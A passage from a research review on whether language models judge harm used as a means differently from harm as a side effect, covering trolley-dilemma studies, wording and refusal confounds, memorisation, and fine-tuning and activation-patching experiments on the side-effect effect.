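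GPT-4 took part in both studies, so a difference between models is unlikely to be the main reason for the conflict. The studies differed in at least three other ways:

| | MoCa | OffTheRails |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | Published dilemmas that differ in several factors at once | Versions of the same scenario |
| Harm | Often death | Mild |
| Answers from GPT-4 | One yes-or-no answer per story | 20 ratings per story |

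Any of these could hide an effect in the first study or help reveal it in the second. As in the experiments on people, ratings can show changes too small to turn a "yes" into a "no". Severity could matter because if a model's responses to any killing are already strongly negative, they have little room to become more negative when the death is a means. Nobody has changed one of these features while keeping the others fixed, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

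The second study deserves more weight because its comparisons were matched. But it shows at most that two models from 2023 judged some mild harms a little more harshly when the story presented the harm as a means, and we can't infer from this how the models would have judged a killing.

### Loop without Man-in-Front

The trolley cases Loop and Man-in-Front offer a cleaner comparison than either set of stories, because neither involves a push. In *Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI*, Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues (2025) tested three small open models on Loop, but with Switch and Footbridge instead of Man-in-Front. The models were Meta's LLaMA 3.1 and a Mistral model, each with 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 billion. The researchers told each model to answer as a person of a given age, nationality and gender, "with all the typical stereotypes of this persona". The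 852 personas came from six countries, and the prompts were in each country's language.

The researchers compared the models with visitors to the Moral Machine website from the same countries and reported how far each model's rate of intervening was above or below the human rate. Adding these differences to the human rates gives the models' rates. The table shows simple averages over the six nationalities.

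| | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 78% | 48% |
| LLaMA | 89% | 84% | 55% |
| Mistral | 85% | 89% | 67% |
| Qwen | 47% | 78% | 36% |

On average, LLaMA followed the human order, but Mistral and Qwen intervened more often in Loop than in Switch, the opposite of what the means principle predicts. Of the 18 combinations of model and nationality, 14 had a higher rate for Loop than for Switch, whereas people in all six countries had a lower rate for Loop. With American personas, who answered in English, all three models intervened more often in Loop.

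Qwen pulled the lever in Switch about 80% of the time with American personas, but only about 20% with French and Brazilian ones. Its low average for Switch therefore probably has more to do with the personas, translations or prompts than with the victim's role, so these results do not show that the models prefer harm as a means. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) found that a change in wording alone can alter GPT-4o's verdict on Switch.

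The French prompts may also contain a mistake. The example that Hatemo and colleagues print for Switch describes pushing a man off a bridge. If they used that prompt in the experiment, the French figures for Switch are really figures for Footbridge. Without the French personas, the rate is still higher for Loop in 12 of 15 combinations, so this error would not explain the pattern. Another language model sorted the answers into intervening and not intervening, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have misclassified some.

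Comparing Switch with Loop nearly isolates the effect of harm being a means rather than a side effect. The results provide no evidence that small models share the means principle, but they are too erratic to rule it out.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five more recent models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Fifteen were trolley-type problems, including Switch, Loop, Footbridge, Transplant (in which a surgeon can kill one healthy patient to save five with his organs) and a case about double effect. Madur compares the models with one another, and each model's answers with and without extra reasoning, but does not compare matched cases, so the study does not isolate the effect of harm as a means.

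It does show why yes-or-no questions would make such a comparison difficult. Madur asked every question three times in each mode, and a model's verdict varied across the three answers in at most seven of the 100 scenarios. When 64% of people permit one act and 53% permit another, researchers can see the gap because people disagree. A model that rarely changes its verdict would probably permit both acts every time, even if its training had given it the same slight preference. To detect that preference, researchers would need ratings, the probabilities behind the answers, or many matched pairs, including some borderline cases.

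### Switch against Footbridge and Transplant

A gap between Switch and Footbridge does not isolate the means distinction, because a model that objected only to pushing people would show the same gap. Neuman, Coleman and Shah (2025), in *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Six Large Language Models*, put moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem to six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1. They studied how the models explain and apply ethical principles, rather than how much a verdict depends on whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

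Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, used a wider range of stories, giving ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 12 dilemmas that Iranian participants had judged in earlier studies. Both models favoured saving the larger number in some dilemmas but not in others. These dilemmas don't isolate the distinction either. In their trolley problem, the number of lives saved also differs, since pushing the stranger saves five workers and flipping the switch saves only three. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) covers many more trolley scenarios, but they mostly vary who is on the track, such as lobsters, robots or a best friend, rather than whether the plan needs the victim.

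The largest gaps come from a benchmark in which models had to follow an explicit rule. In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas, with and without a ranked list of moral priorities. One list put reducing harm to humans first, which in a trolley case requires sacrificing one person to save five. Each model chose an action ten times for each version of a dilemma, with some randomness in its answers.

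All ten models pulled the lever in Switch in more than 90% of runs. In Footbridge, nine of the ten left the man alone in more than half of the runs, even when the list required them to push him. The models followed the rule least in Lifeboat, which involves throwing one person out of an overcrowded boat, and in Transplant, which involves killing a patient for his organs. In Transplant, most models let the five patients die.

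Refusals explain only a small part of this. Singh and colleagues counted a refusal as doing nothing, which could make a model seem more opposed to the sacrifice than it was. Gpt-oss-20b refused 19% of all prompts and 29% of the medical ones, but the other nine models refused less than 2.6%.

Singh and colleagues compare the pattern with human sensitivity to direct contact, to actions and omissions, and to harm as a means, but their cases cannot separate these influences. The man in Footbridge and the patient in Transplant are both means to saving the others, but the agent also harms them directly. Transplant also involves a doctor's duty to a patient. The lists of priorities do not separate the influences either, because the relevant rule prohibits direct physical harm and does not mention harm as a means.

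In Lifeboat, the other passengers need the person out of the boat, but they do not need him to drown, because the boat would be just as light if he swam safely to shore. His death is therefore a side effect, as it is in Switch, yet the models resisted throwing him out. The means principle cannot explain that resistance. An aversion to direct physical harm easily explains it, and might also account for much of what the models did in Footbridge and Transplant.

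To separate the two, researchers have to vary them independently, as Greene and colleagues tried to do with people. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*. It has 23 dilemmas, each in eight versions that vary whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the force is direct or indirect, and whether the agent benefits. In nine of the dilemmas, the ratio of lives saved to lives lost also varies from 1:10 to 10:1. The researchers gave the dilemmas to six models that process both images and text, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

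This design isolates the means distinction if the stories change the role of the harm and not just its description. But Yang and colleagues focus on how models respond when a dilemma is shown as a picture instead of described in writing. In the written versions, LLaMA 3.2 had a 10% probability of acting when this would sacrifice ten people to save one, and 60% when it would sacrifice one to save ten. With pictures, the probability stayed between 30% and 35% regardless of how many people would be saved or sacrificed. The written versions are therefore a better starting point for measuring the effect of harm as a means, because there the models at least respond to how many people live or die. The code and data are public, so other researchers could compare means and side effects separately for direct and indirect force.

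## How far wording, refusals and memory explain the models' answers

In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever in Switch in 14% of its answers to one wording of the question and 99% or 100% of its answers to two others. So a gap between a model's verdicts on two trolley cases may have little to do with the victim's role in the plan. It could come from how researchers ask the question, refusals to answer, or well-known answers in the training text.

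### One question in four wordings

These figures come from Himmelreich, who repeated an experiment by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025). In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, they asked whether better reasoning makes models more utilitarian, meaning readier to choose whatever has the best overall result. They compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a "reasoning model" that OpenAI trained to work through a problem before answering. Their prompt for Switch began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and limited the answer to yes or no and the number of deaths. They sent this prompt and a similar one for Footbridge to each model 1,000 times.

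| | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Switch | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| o1-mini, Switch | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o, Footbridge | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| o1-mini, Footbridge | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had become more utilitarian as its logical abilities grew, but they acknowledged that they had not varied the prompts. Himmelreich varied them and, because OpenAI had retired o1-mini, tested two later reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, along with two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. One new prompt reversed the options to "No or Yes", another described the story instead of naming it, and a third asked whether the act was "morally permissible". Each model answered each version 100 times. The first figure in each cell is approval of pulling the lever, and the second is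 approval of pushing the man.

| | Original | Options reversed | Story described | "Morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% / 0% | 14% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 99% / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% / 7% | 88% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% / 2% | 100% / 2% | 100% / 71% | 100% / 53% |
| o3 | 86% / 5% | 94% / 6% | 94% / 43% | 97% / 9% |

In all 16 comparisons, the models approved of pulling the lever more often than of pushing the man. The direction of the gap is therefore reliable for these models, but its size varies from 8 to 100 percentage points. If a model tested with a single wording showed a gap as small as the 11 points found in people between Man-in-Front and Loop, we could not tell whether the gap would remain under another wording.

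The results also weaken the claim that reasoning makes models more utilitarian. In Switch, all four models approved of pulling the lever at least 94% of the time under the last two wordings. In Footbridge, the reasoning models approved of pushing more often when the prompt described the story, but GPT-4o-mini had the highest approval rate, 92%. That model's answers deserve little weight, because it also answered "yes" to a Switch prompt that reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no".

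"Should I push?" and "Is it morally permissible to push?" are different questions, though Himmelreich treats them as equivalent. Someone could consistently think pushing is allowed and still advise against it. This difference may explain part of GPT-4o-mini's jump in Footbridge, but it can't explain GPT-4o's jump in Switch, where describing the story had the same effect as asking about permissibility.

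Results varied even when the prompt stayed the same. GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% of the time nine days later, with the same model version and settings. The second figure comes from only 100 answers, but chance alone would rarely produce so large a drop. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed a safety filter outside the model, but did not record the code that could have revealed a change in OpenAI's systems. A researcher who tested means cases one week and side-effect cases the next could mistake this kind of change for a moral distinction. Mixing the two kinds of case within each session would avoid this problem.

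### What to do with refusals

When GPT-4o approved of pulling the lever in only 14% of its answers, it said no in 17%, refused to answer in 21% and gave no clear verdict in 48%. Himmelreich concludes that the request for advice triggered safety behaviour that hid the model's usual approval. This is probably part of the explanation. But the prompt that described the story differed only in its opening and still got approval every time, so a request for advice was not enough by itself to cause the refusals.

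In Footbridge, the way researchers count refusals can change the result. Given the original prompt, o3-mini refused 86% of the time, said no 12% and said yes 2%. Its approval rate is 2% if refusals count as disapproval, but 2 out of 14, or 14%, if researchers leave them out. Leaving out refusals also raises o1-mini's approval of pushing in the earlier study from 40% to 60%. When the prompt described the story, o3-mini never refused and approved of pushing 71% of the time, which neither way of counting would have predicted.

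Other researchers keep asking until they get an answer. Barabadi and colleagues, for example, sent a standard follow-up telling the model to choose one of the options. This avoids gaps in the data, but a verdict a model gives only after a second request may differ from one it gives freely. It is safer to report refusals separately and look for a wording that causes few of them.

Refusals could also be mistaken for an effect of harm as a means. Pfeffer and colleagues think o1-mini's refusals most likely came from restrictions on violent content. Such restrictions would affect a question about pushing someone off a bridge more than one about pulling a lever. If researchers counted the refusals as disapproval, the model would seem to disapprove of using the man as a means, even if it was only reacting to violent language. Comparing Loop with Man-in-Front reduces this risk, because the agent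 pulls the same lever in both.

### A preference for inaction and for "no"

Models that do answer may still favour one kind of answer regardless of the story. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025), begins with a study in which GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 and 285 people from a representative US sample responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the models recommended inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

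The models also tended to answer "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate needs help. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it instead of helping. In dilemmas based on posts from an online advice forum, reversing the question in this way changed people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by averages of 9.8 to 33.7 points.

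The models' preference for inaction can look like a moral principle. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on as before. If they had been asked only questions where altruism required no action, they would have seemed almost perfectly altruistic.

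A preference for inaction could also look like a means effect in unmatched dilemmas, such as those in MoCa, if the agent acts in more of the means stories than the side-effect stories.

In matched stories, a tendency to say "no" can exaggerate or hide a real difference. Suppose a model would approve of an act 90% of the time when the harm is a side effect and 80% of the time when it is a means. The odds of approval are 9 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the tendency to say "no" divides both odds by 8, approval falls to 53% and 33%, and the gap doubles from 10 points to 20. If it divides them by 400, approval falls to about 2% and 1%, and the gap almost disappears. The odds ratio is 2.25 in every case, so it is a better measure than the gap in percentage points. But when approval is as rare as 1% or 2%, researchers need thousands of answers to estimate the ratio well. Asking each question in both directions,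 so that "yes" means approval in one version and disapproval in the other, helps separate the model's verdict from its preference for "yes" or "no".

The last of the four studies traced both biases in Llama 3.1 to its fine-tuning as a chatbot. Meta's chatbot version showed them, but the base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that researchers fine-tuned on answers from psychology experiments. A chatbot's reluctance to endorse a harmful act may therefore reflect what its developers and users considered good behaviour for a chatbot, not a view about that act.

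### Reasons before and after the answer

A model's stated reasons don't settle whether the victim's role affects its judgment. People often cannot explain why they judge means and side-effect cases differently, and models' explanations also have problems, especially when they come after the answer.

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave a wide range of models 640 dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The model had to choose which of two people or groups to save. In one condition, it reasoned step by step before choosing, and in the other, it chose first and then explained. Another language model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Half of the types were consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and half were deontological, appealing to duties or rules such as treating everyone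 equally.

| | Reasoning first | Choosing first |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share of the reasons | 53% | 62% |
| Score for saving the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.64 |

When the models chose first, they appealed to consequences more in their explanations but saved the larger group less often. This makes it doubtful that the explanations describe how the models chose. Reasons given before the choices were also more strongly related to them. Samway and colleagues suggest that reasoning written before a choice is the more faithful guide, but note that even this may not reveal what produced the answer.

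They also describe the earlier reasoning as mostly deontological, although it falls slightly on the consequentialist side in their own averages. The labels are debatable, since a consequentialist might also want to save the vulnerable. None of the 640 dilemmas tests the means principle, because saving the others never depends on anyone's death.

Madur tested how extra reasoning affects verdicts by comparing each model's answers in an "instant" mode and a "thinking" mode. This isolates the effect of reasoning better than Pfeffer and colleagues' comparison of two different models, which could have differed in many other ways. The verdict changed in 1% of the 100 scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. The ethical theory that the model named as its basis changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios, but the models did not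 generally move towards utilitarianism.

In thinking mode, Claude used an average of 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, and Qwen used 2,639. Claude's verdicts may have been stable partly because it did so little extra reasoning. In the 21 scenarios on which the models disagreed, including versions of Footbridge, thinking brought their verdicts somewhat closer together, but this effect would not remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

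Rewording also changed the verdicts of Madur's models less than it changed GPT-4o's. The test included ten pairs of scenarios that differed only in wording, and every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of them in both modes. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and all the questions had the same format. Still, the instability that Himmelreich found in older models may not be typical of newer ones.

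### Stable answers that the model may have memorised

A model can also give stable answers because it has learned them. Switch and Footbridge appear in textbooks, blogs and research papers, often with the usual verdicts and an explanation of why they differ. When Madur asked GPT-5.5 about Switch, it wrote in its explanation that the worker was not a means "in the same direct way as in some other trolley variants", although the prompt had not mentioned any other variants. The model had evidently learned about the distinction, but the distinction may not have affected its verdict.

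GPT-4o's answers raise the same doubt. It was one of the models that Cheung, Maier and Lieder found reluctant to recommend action in realistic dilemmas, yet it approved of pulling the lever every time Himmelreich described Switch to it. Saving five people instead of one may be an easier choice, or the model may have learned the usual answer to this story.

Julia Haas and a team from Google DeepMind and several universities discussed this problem in *Nature* in 2026. They distinguish moral performance, or giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving those answers because of the morally relevant considerations. Joshua May, a team member who also co-wrote the meta-analysis with Feltz, told UAB Reporter (2026), "You can perform well but not understand." In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly object that existing tests focus mainly on whether models match human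 judgments.

Memorisation is a concern when testing models for the means principle because people's usual verdicts are well known. A model that has learned "pull the lever, but don't push the man" will reproduce the gap between Switch and Footbridge under many different wordings, as long as it recognises the stories. Rewording a famous case can therefore show that a model's answers are unstable, but stable answers may still be memorised.

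A better test changes a few words so that the story looks familiar but means something different. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, did this with 30 short descriptions of behaviour. They asked 374 people and four models to rate how ethical each act was, from −4 to +4. People rated either the original or the altered descriptions. These are two of the pairs:

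| Description | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |

The beard example is especially relevant because only the purpose of the act changes. People's average rating rose by more than three points, while GPT-4o-mini's hardly changed. Across all 30 pairs, the average change was 2.20 points for people and 0.42 for the model. The model's ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's on the original descriptions (0.99), but the correlation fell to 0.53 on the altered ones.

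Some of the altered descriptions are absurd, such as one about closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people may have been unsure how to rate them. The ratings from Llama 3.1 and Centaur also shifted more than GPT-4o-mini's, though still less than people's. All four models are old, and current ones may not fail to the same degree. But the experiment shows that a model can match human ratings almost perfectly and still respond little to a change that people consider decisive.

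Haas's team recommends questions that models cannot have seen, several wordings and formats for each, and changes to both relevant and irrelevant details. For example, a verdict on a lie should change if the lie is part of a surprise party, but not if someone tells it on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. The course page *Moral evaluations* offers a comparison with two chess positions that look almost the same but differ in tactics because one pawn has moved.

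To test the means principle, researchers could write a new pair of stories about a chemical leak that threatens five workers. An engineer can divert the leak into a channel, where it will kill one person. In the side-effect version, a wall at the end of the channel contains the leak, while in the means version it stops only because the person's body blocks a drain. The story is unfamiliar, and both versions describe one act and one death. Researchers could then reword both versions, reverse the question and change irrelevant details, such as the colour of the engineer's jacket. If approval were consistently lower in the means version and the irrelevant details made no difference, memorised trolley answers would be an unlikely explanation. OffTheRails used a similar design, but its wording revealed which version was which.

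Poorly designed tests can also underestimate models. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, revisited a benchmark that scores models' answers to dilemmas against lists of considerations written by philosophers. Claude Opus 4.6's ordinary answers scored 71%, but when the researchers asked it to write such a list, it covered 89% of the philosophers' points. A model may therefore recognise that someone is using the victim even if its answer doesn't mention this. However, the list-writing task may be too easy, since a LLaMA model with only 3 billion parameters scored 81% on it. A model may also list a consideration without giving it weight in a verdict.

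### Whether models' verdicts shift as people's do

The means principle concerns how a verdict changes when the role of the harm changes. A model could agree with people about many separate cases and still respond differently from them to that change. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested for this kind of mismatch in 22 models, using 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them.

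Researchers changed the dilemmas in up to three ways, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with people close to the agent. They asked each question in three formats and with the options in both orders, which reduces the influence of any one wording. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points.

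A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of a similar size but a different pattern. People shifted most when the victims were close to the agent (12 points) and least when the story spelled out the benefits (8 points), whereas most models reacted most strongly to the benefits. Agreement on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to agreement on the shifts:

| Model | Agreement with people on the original dilemmas | Correlation with people's shifts: benefits | Suffering | Closeness |
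|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 0.17 | −0.12 | 0.43 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people least on the original dilemmas, but its judgments shifted most like theirs under two of the three changes. These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 20 dilemmas. An observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8, so the ranking of the models could easily change in a larger survey. Sauter and Schirmer did not vary whether the harm was a means or a side effect, but their method would suit that question. Researchers could measure how far people's approval drops in each of several dozen new pairs of stories that differ in this way, and check whether a model's approval drops most in the same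 pairs.

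## The side-effect effect in language models and where it comes from

Several chatbots from 2023 and 2024 show the side-effect effect, some more strongly than people do. The source of the effect is less clear. In one experiment, base models showed almost no effect and their fine-tuned versions showed a clear one. Fine-tuning may have created the effect or taught the models to express something they had already learned from human writing.

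### Four chatbots and the chairman

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) gave Knobe's chairman story to GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. They collected 100 answers from each model, using settings that make answers vary more. GPT-4, Claude and Gemini always answered that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and never that he helped it intentionally. Llama 2 showed a smaller but still significant difference. In Knobe's original experiment, 82% of people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 23% said he helped it intentionally.

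These models could split 100% to 0% even if their tendency is no stronger than people's. A model that has learned exactly how often people give each answer, but always produces the more common one, will answer "yes" every time for harm and "no" every time for help. Almeida and colleagues found that the models' answers varied less than people's in most of their eight experiments, so the reduced variation could explain much of the exaggeration.

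The models also rated blame or praise before they answered the intention question, and the first answer could have influenced the second. Claude's answers are some evidence against this. Its ratings of blame and praise differed much less than the other models' did, yet its answers about intention split just as completely. The models could also have remembered the results from their training data, because the chairman story is famous. However, GPT-4 also came close to human answers in a still unpublished experiment on deception, so it can match people without having seen the results.

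GPT-3.5, an older model, lacked part of the human pattern. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), it gave the chairman the highest level of blame for the harm in every answer and the highest level of praise for the help in 99.2% of answers, whereas people give him far less praise than blame. The test measured only blame and praise, so it doesn't show how GPT-3.5 would have judged intention.

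### Before and after fine-tuning

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) compares base models with their fine-tuned versions to find out when models acquire the effect. It uses 80 short stories, half with a bad side effect and half with a good one. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The model rates how intentionally Bill caused the deaths, from 0 to 10.

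Each model rated every story 283 times, with some randomness in its answers. The researchers chose that number to match the number of participants in an earlier study of people. They measured the effect as the average rating for bad side effects minus the average rating for good ones. For comparison, they used ratings that 22 people had given to 20 of the stories.

| | Base: bad / good | Base: gap | Fine-tuned: bad / good | Fine-tuned: gap |
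|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.63 / 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 / 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.56 / 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 / 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 / 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 / 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 / 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 / 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 / 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 / 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 / 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 / 3.76 | 6.07 |

The gap in people was 3.15 (7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones). The gap was larger in the two larger Gemma models, roughly the same in the smallest Gemma, and only about half as large in the Llama and Mistral models. Raimondi and colleagues write that language models often amplify human biases of this kind, but only two of their six fine-tuned models did so. The human figure is also imprecise because it comes from so few people.

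In five of the six models, fine-tuning also raised the intentionality ratings for good side effects, though by less than for bad ones. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1, for example, rated bad side effects about as people did, but it rated good ones as fairly intentional, two points higher than people did. This is the main reason its gap between bad and good side effects is smaller than the human gap.

The increase after fine-tuning is large and appears in all three model families, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance in sampling. But the 283 runs are repeated answers from one model, not from independent participants. The significance tests are therefore good evidence that the model would produce the same result if it rated these 80 stories again, but much weaker evidence that the same gap would appear with new stories. Both this experiment and Almeida and colleagues' used models released in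 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

### Did fine-tuning create the effect?

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the models learn the effect during fine-tuning. Base models may instead be bad at using the rating scale, producing a number after the word "Answer:" that has little to do with the story. If a base model gave a meaningful rating one time in eight and an arbitrary number otherwise, a true gap of 3.83 would shrink to about 0.48, close to the 0.51 that the researchers found in the base version of Gemma 2 9B. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 gives 0.20, and the observed gap was 0.24.

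Mistral and the two smallest models showed almost no gap before fine-tuning, although they might have used the scale even less reliably. But the gaps in the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 9B are too large to be chance variation between runs, so some of the asymmetry was apparently there before fine-tuning.

Raimondi and colleagues could have used easy cases to check whether the base model can use the rating scale, but they report no such check. A model that can use the scale should give a high rating to someone who kills a rival according to plan, and a low one to someone who trips and breaks a vase. If a base model rates these two cases alike, we cannot infer anything about what it has learned from its failure to separate good from bad side effects. The researchers could also have avoided the scale by comparing the probabilities that the base model assigns to "yes" and "no".

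Their explanation is less clear than their conclusion. In one place they write that fine-tuning introduces the bias, and in another that fine-tuning amplifies asymmetries latent in the base model. They cite *Instructed to Bias* (2023) as evidence that fine-tuning on instructions produces biases that base models lack. That paper found stronger biases after fine-tuning but left open whether they come from the original training, from fine-tuning or from both.

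*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested whether language models' cognitive biases come from their original training or from their instruction data. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky took two base models, OLMo and T5, and fine-tuned each separately on OLMo's instruction data and on T5's. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds and measured 32 biases. If a bias comes from the instruction data, it should be similar in models fine-tuned on the same data, whereas a bias from the original training should be similar in models with the same base.

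The base model mattered more than the instruction data. On a measure where 1 means perfectly separate groups and 0 means no separation, grouping the models by base scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03. Both groupings were loose, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can mislead, as with belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For valid arguments, both base models scored close to zero. After each was fine-tuned on its own instruction data, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo scored −0.32. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most of the T5 models stayed positive and most of the OLMo models stayed negative. The direction of the bias depended on the base model, even though the bias was not visible in either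 base model.

The side-effect effect could work the same way, but Itzhak and colleagues do not report testing it. Researchers could repeat the swap with stories like Bill's. They could also fine-tune a base model only on neutral rating tasks, such as judging the length of films or the difficulty of recipes. If the effect appeared after that, the model must have learned it earlier, because the neutral tasks would not have taught it. If it appeared only after training on people's preferences between replies, Raimondi and colleagues' conclusion would be much stronger.

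### Replacing a model's activations

Raimondi and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the models. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them through a series of layers. It uses the activations from the last layer to predict the next word.

The researchers first compared the average activations for the bad stories with those for the good stories. The averages hardly differed in the base models but differed more in the fine-tuned models, especially in the middle and later layers. This is weak evidence of where the effect arises, because the stories also differ in their wording. A difference in activations between a story about killing and one about saving may have nothing to do with intention.

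A stronger method is layer patching, which changes the activations and measures what happens to the answer. It works like this:

1. Give the same story to the base model and the fine-tuned model.
2. Choose a layer and record the base model's activations there.
3. Overwrite the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer with the recorded ones.
4. Let the fine-tuned model's remaining layers finish the computation, and read off the rating.
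5. Do this for all 80 stories and calculate the gap between bad and good side effects.
6. Start again with the next layer.

The patch does not change the model's stored parameters and lasts for only one answer. At the best layer, it reduced the gap from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that the effect is located in a small set of middle and later layers, and that patching one of them can remove it.

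### Why one patch does not locate the effect

The activations at a given layer contain the results of all the layers before it, so when the researchers patch layer 11 of Llama's 32 layers, they replace everything the fine-tuned model has computed up to that point. The patched model uses the base model's computation for the first third of the layers and the fine-tuned model's for the rest.

A patch after the last layer would make the hybrid almost entirely the base model, so its gap would have to be close to the base model's. It is more informative that a fairly early patch also removes the effect. This suggests that the later fine-tuned layers cannot produce the effect from the base model's activations and depend on something that fine-tuning changed earlier in the network. That change could be spread over all of the first 11 layers. To test a single layer, researchers would have to replace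 only what that layer adds and keep the earlier layers' output. They could also patch activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model to see whether the effect appears there.

A gap of zero is also ambiguous, because a hybrid would have no gap if it gave every story the same rating, such as a 5. The two zeros are smaller than the base models' gaps of 0.24 and 0.06. This could be a result of such uniform ratings, or of choosing the best of many layers on the same 80 stories. The average ratings for bad and good side effects after the patch would help to settle this, but the paper's table gives only the difference between them.

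The researchers did check that the patched models still worked, using four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores changed little on average. But the base models also did well on most of these tests, so a patched model could pass them and still be as bad as a base model at using a rating scale. The exception is TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods, on which fine-tuning had clearly helped:

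| TruthfulQA score | Base | Fine-tuned | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.451 | 0.541 | 0.534 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.426 | 0.559 | 0.461 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.454 | 0.602 | 0.554 |

The patch erased about three quarters of Mistral's gain from fine-tuning. Mistral's average over the four tests doesn't show this loss because its scores on two other tests rose. So, at least in Mistral, the patch removed much more than the side-effect effect.

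### Intention, blame and rules inside the model

Two studies from October 2026 looked for related distinctions in models' internal activations. Both used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a piece of information from those activations. If a probe succeeds, researchers can strengthen or weaken the pattern it detects and see whether the model's answer changes.

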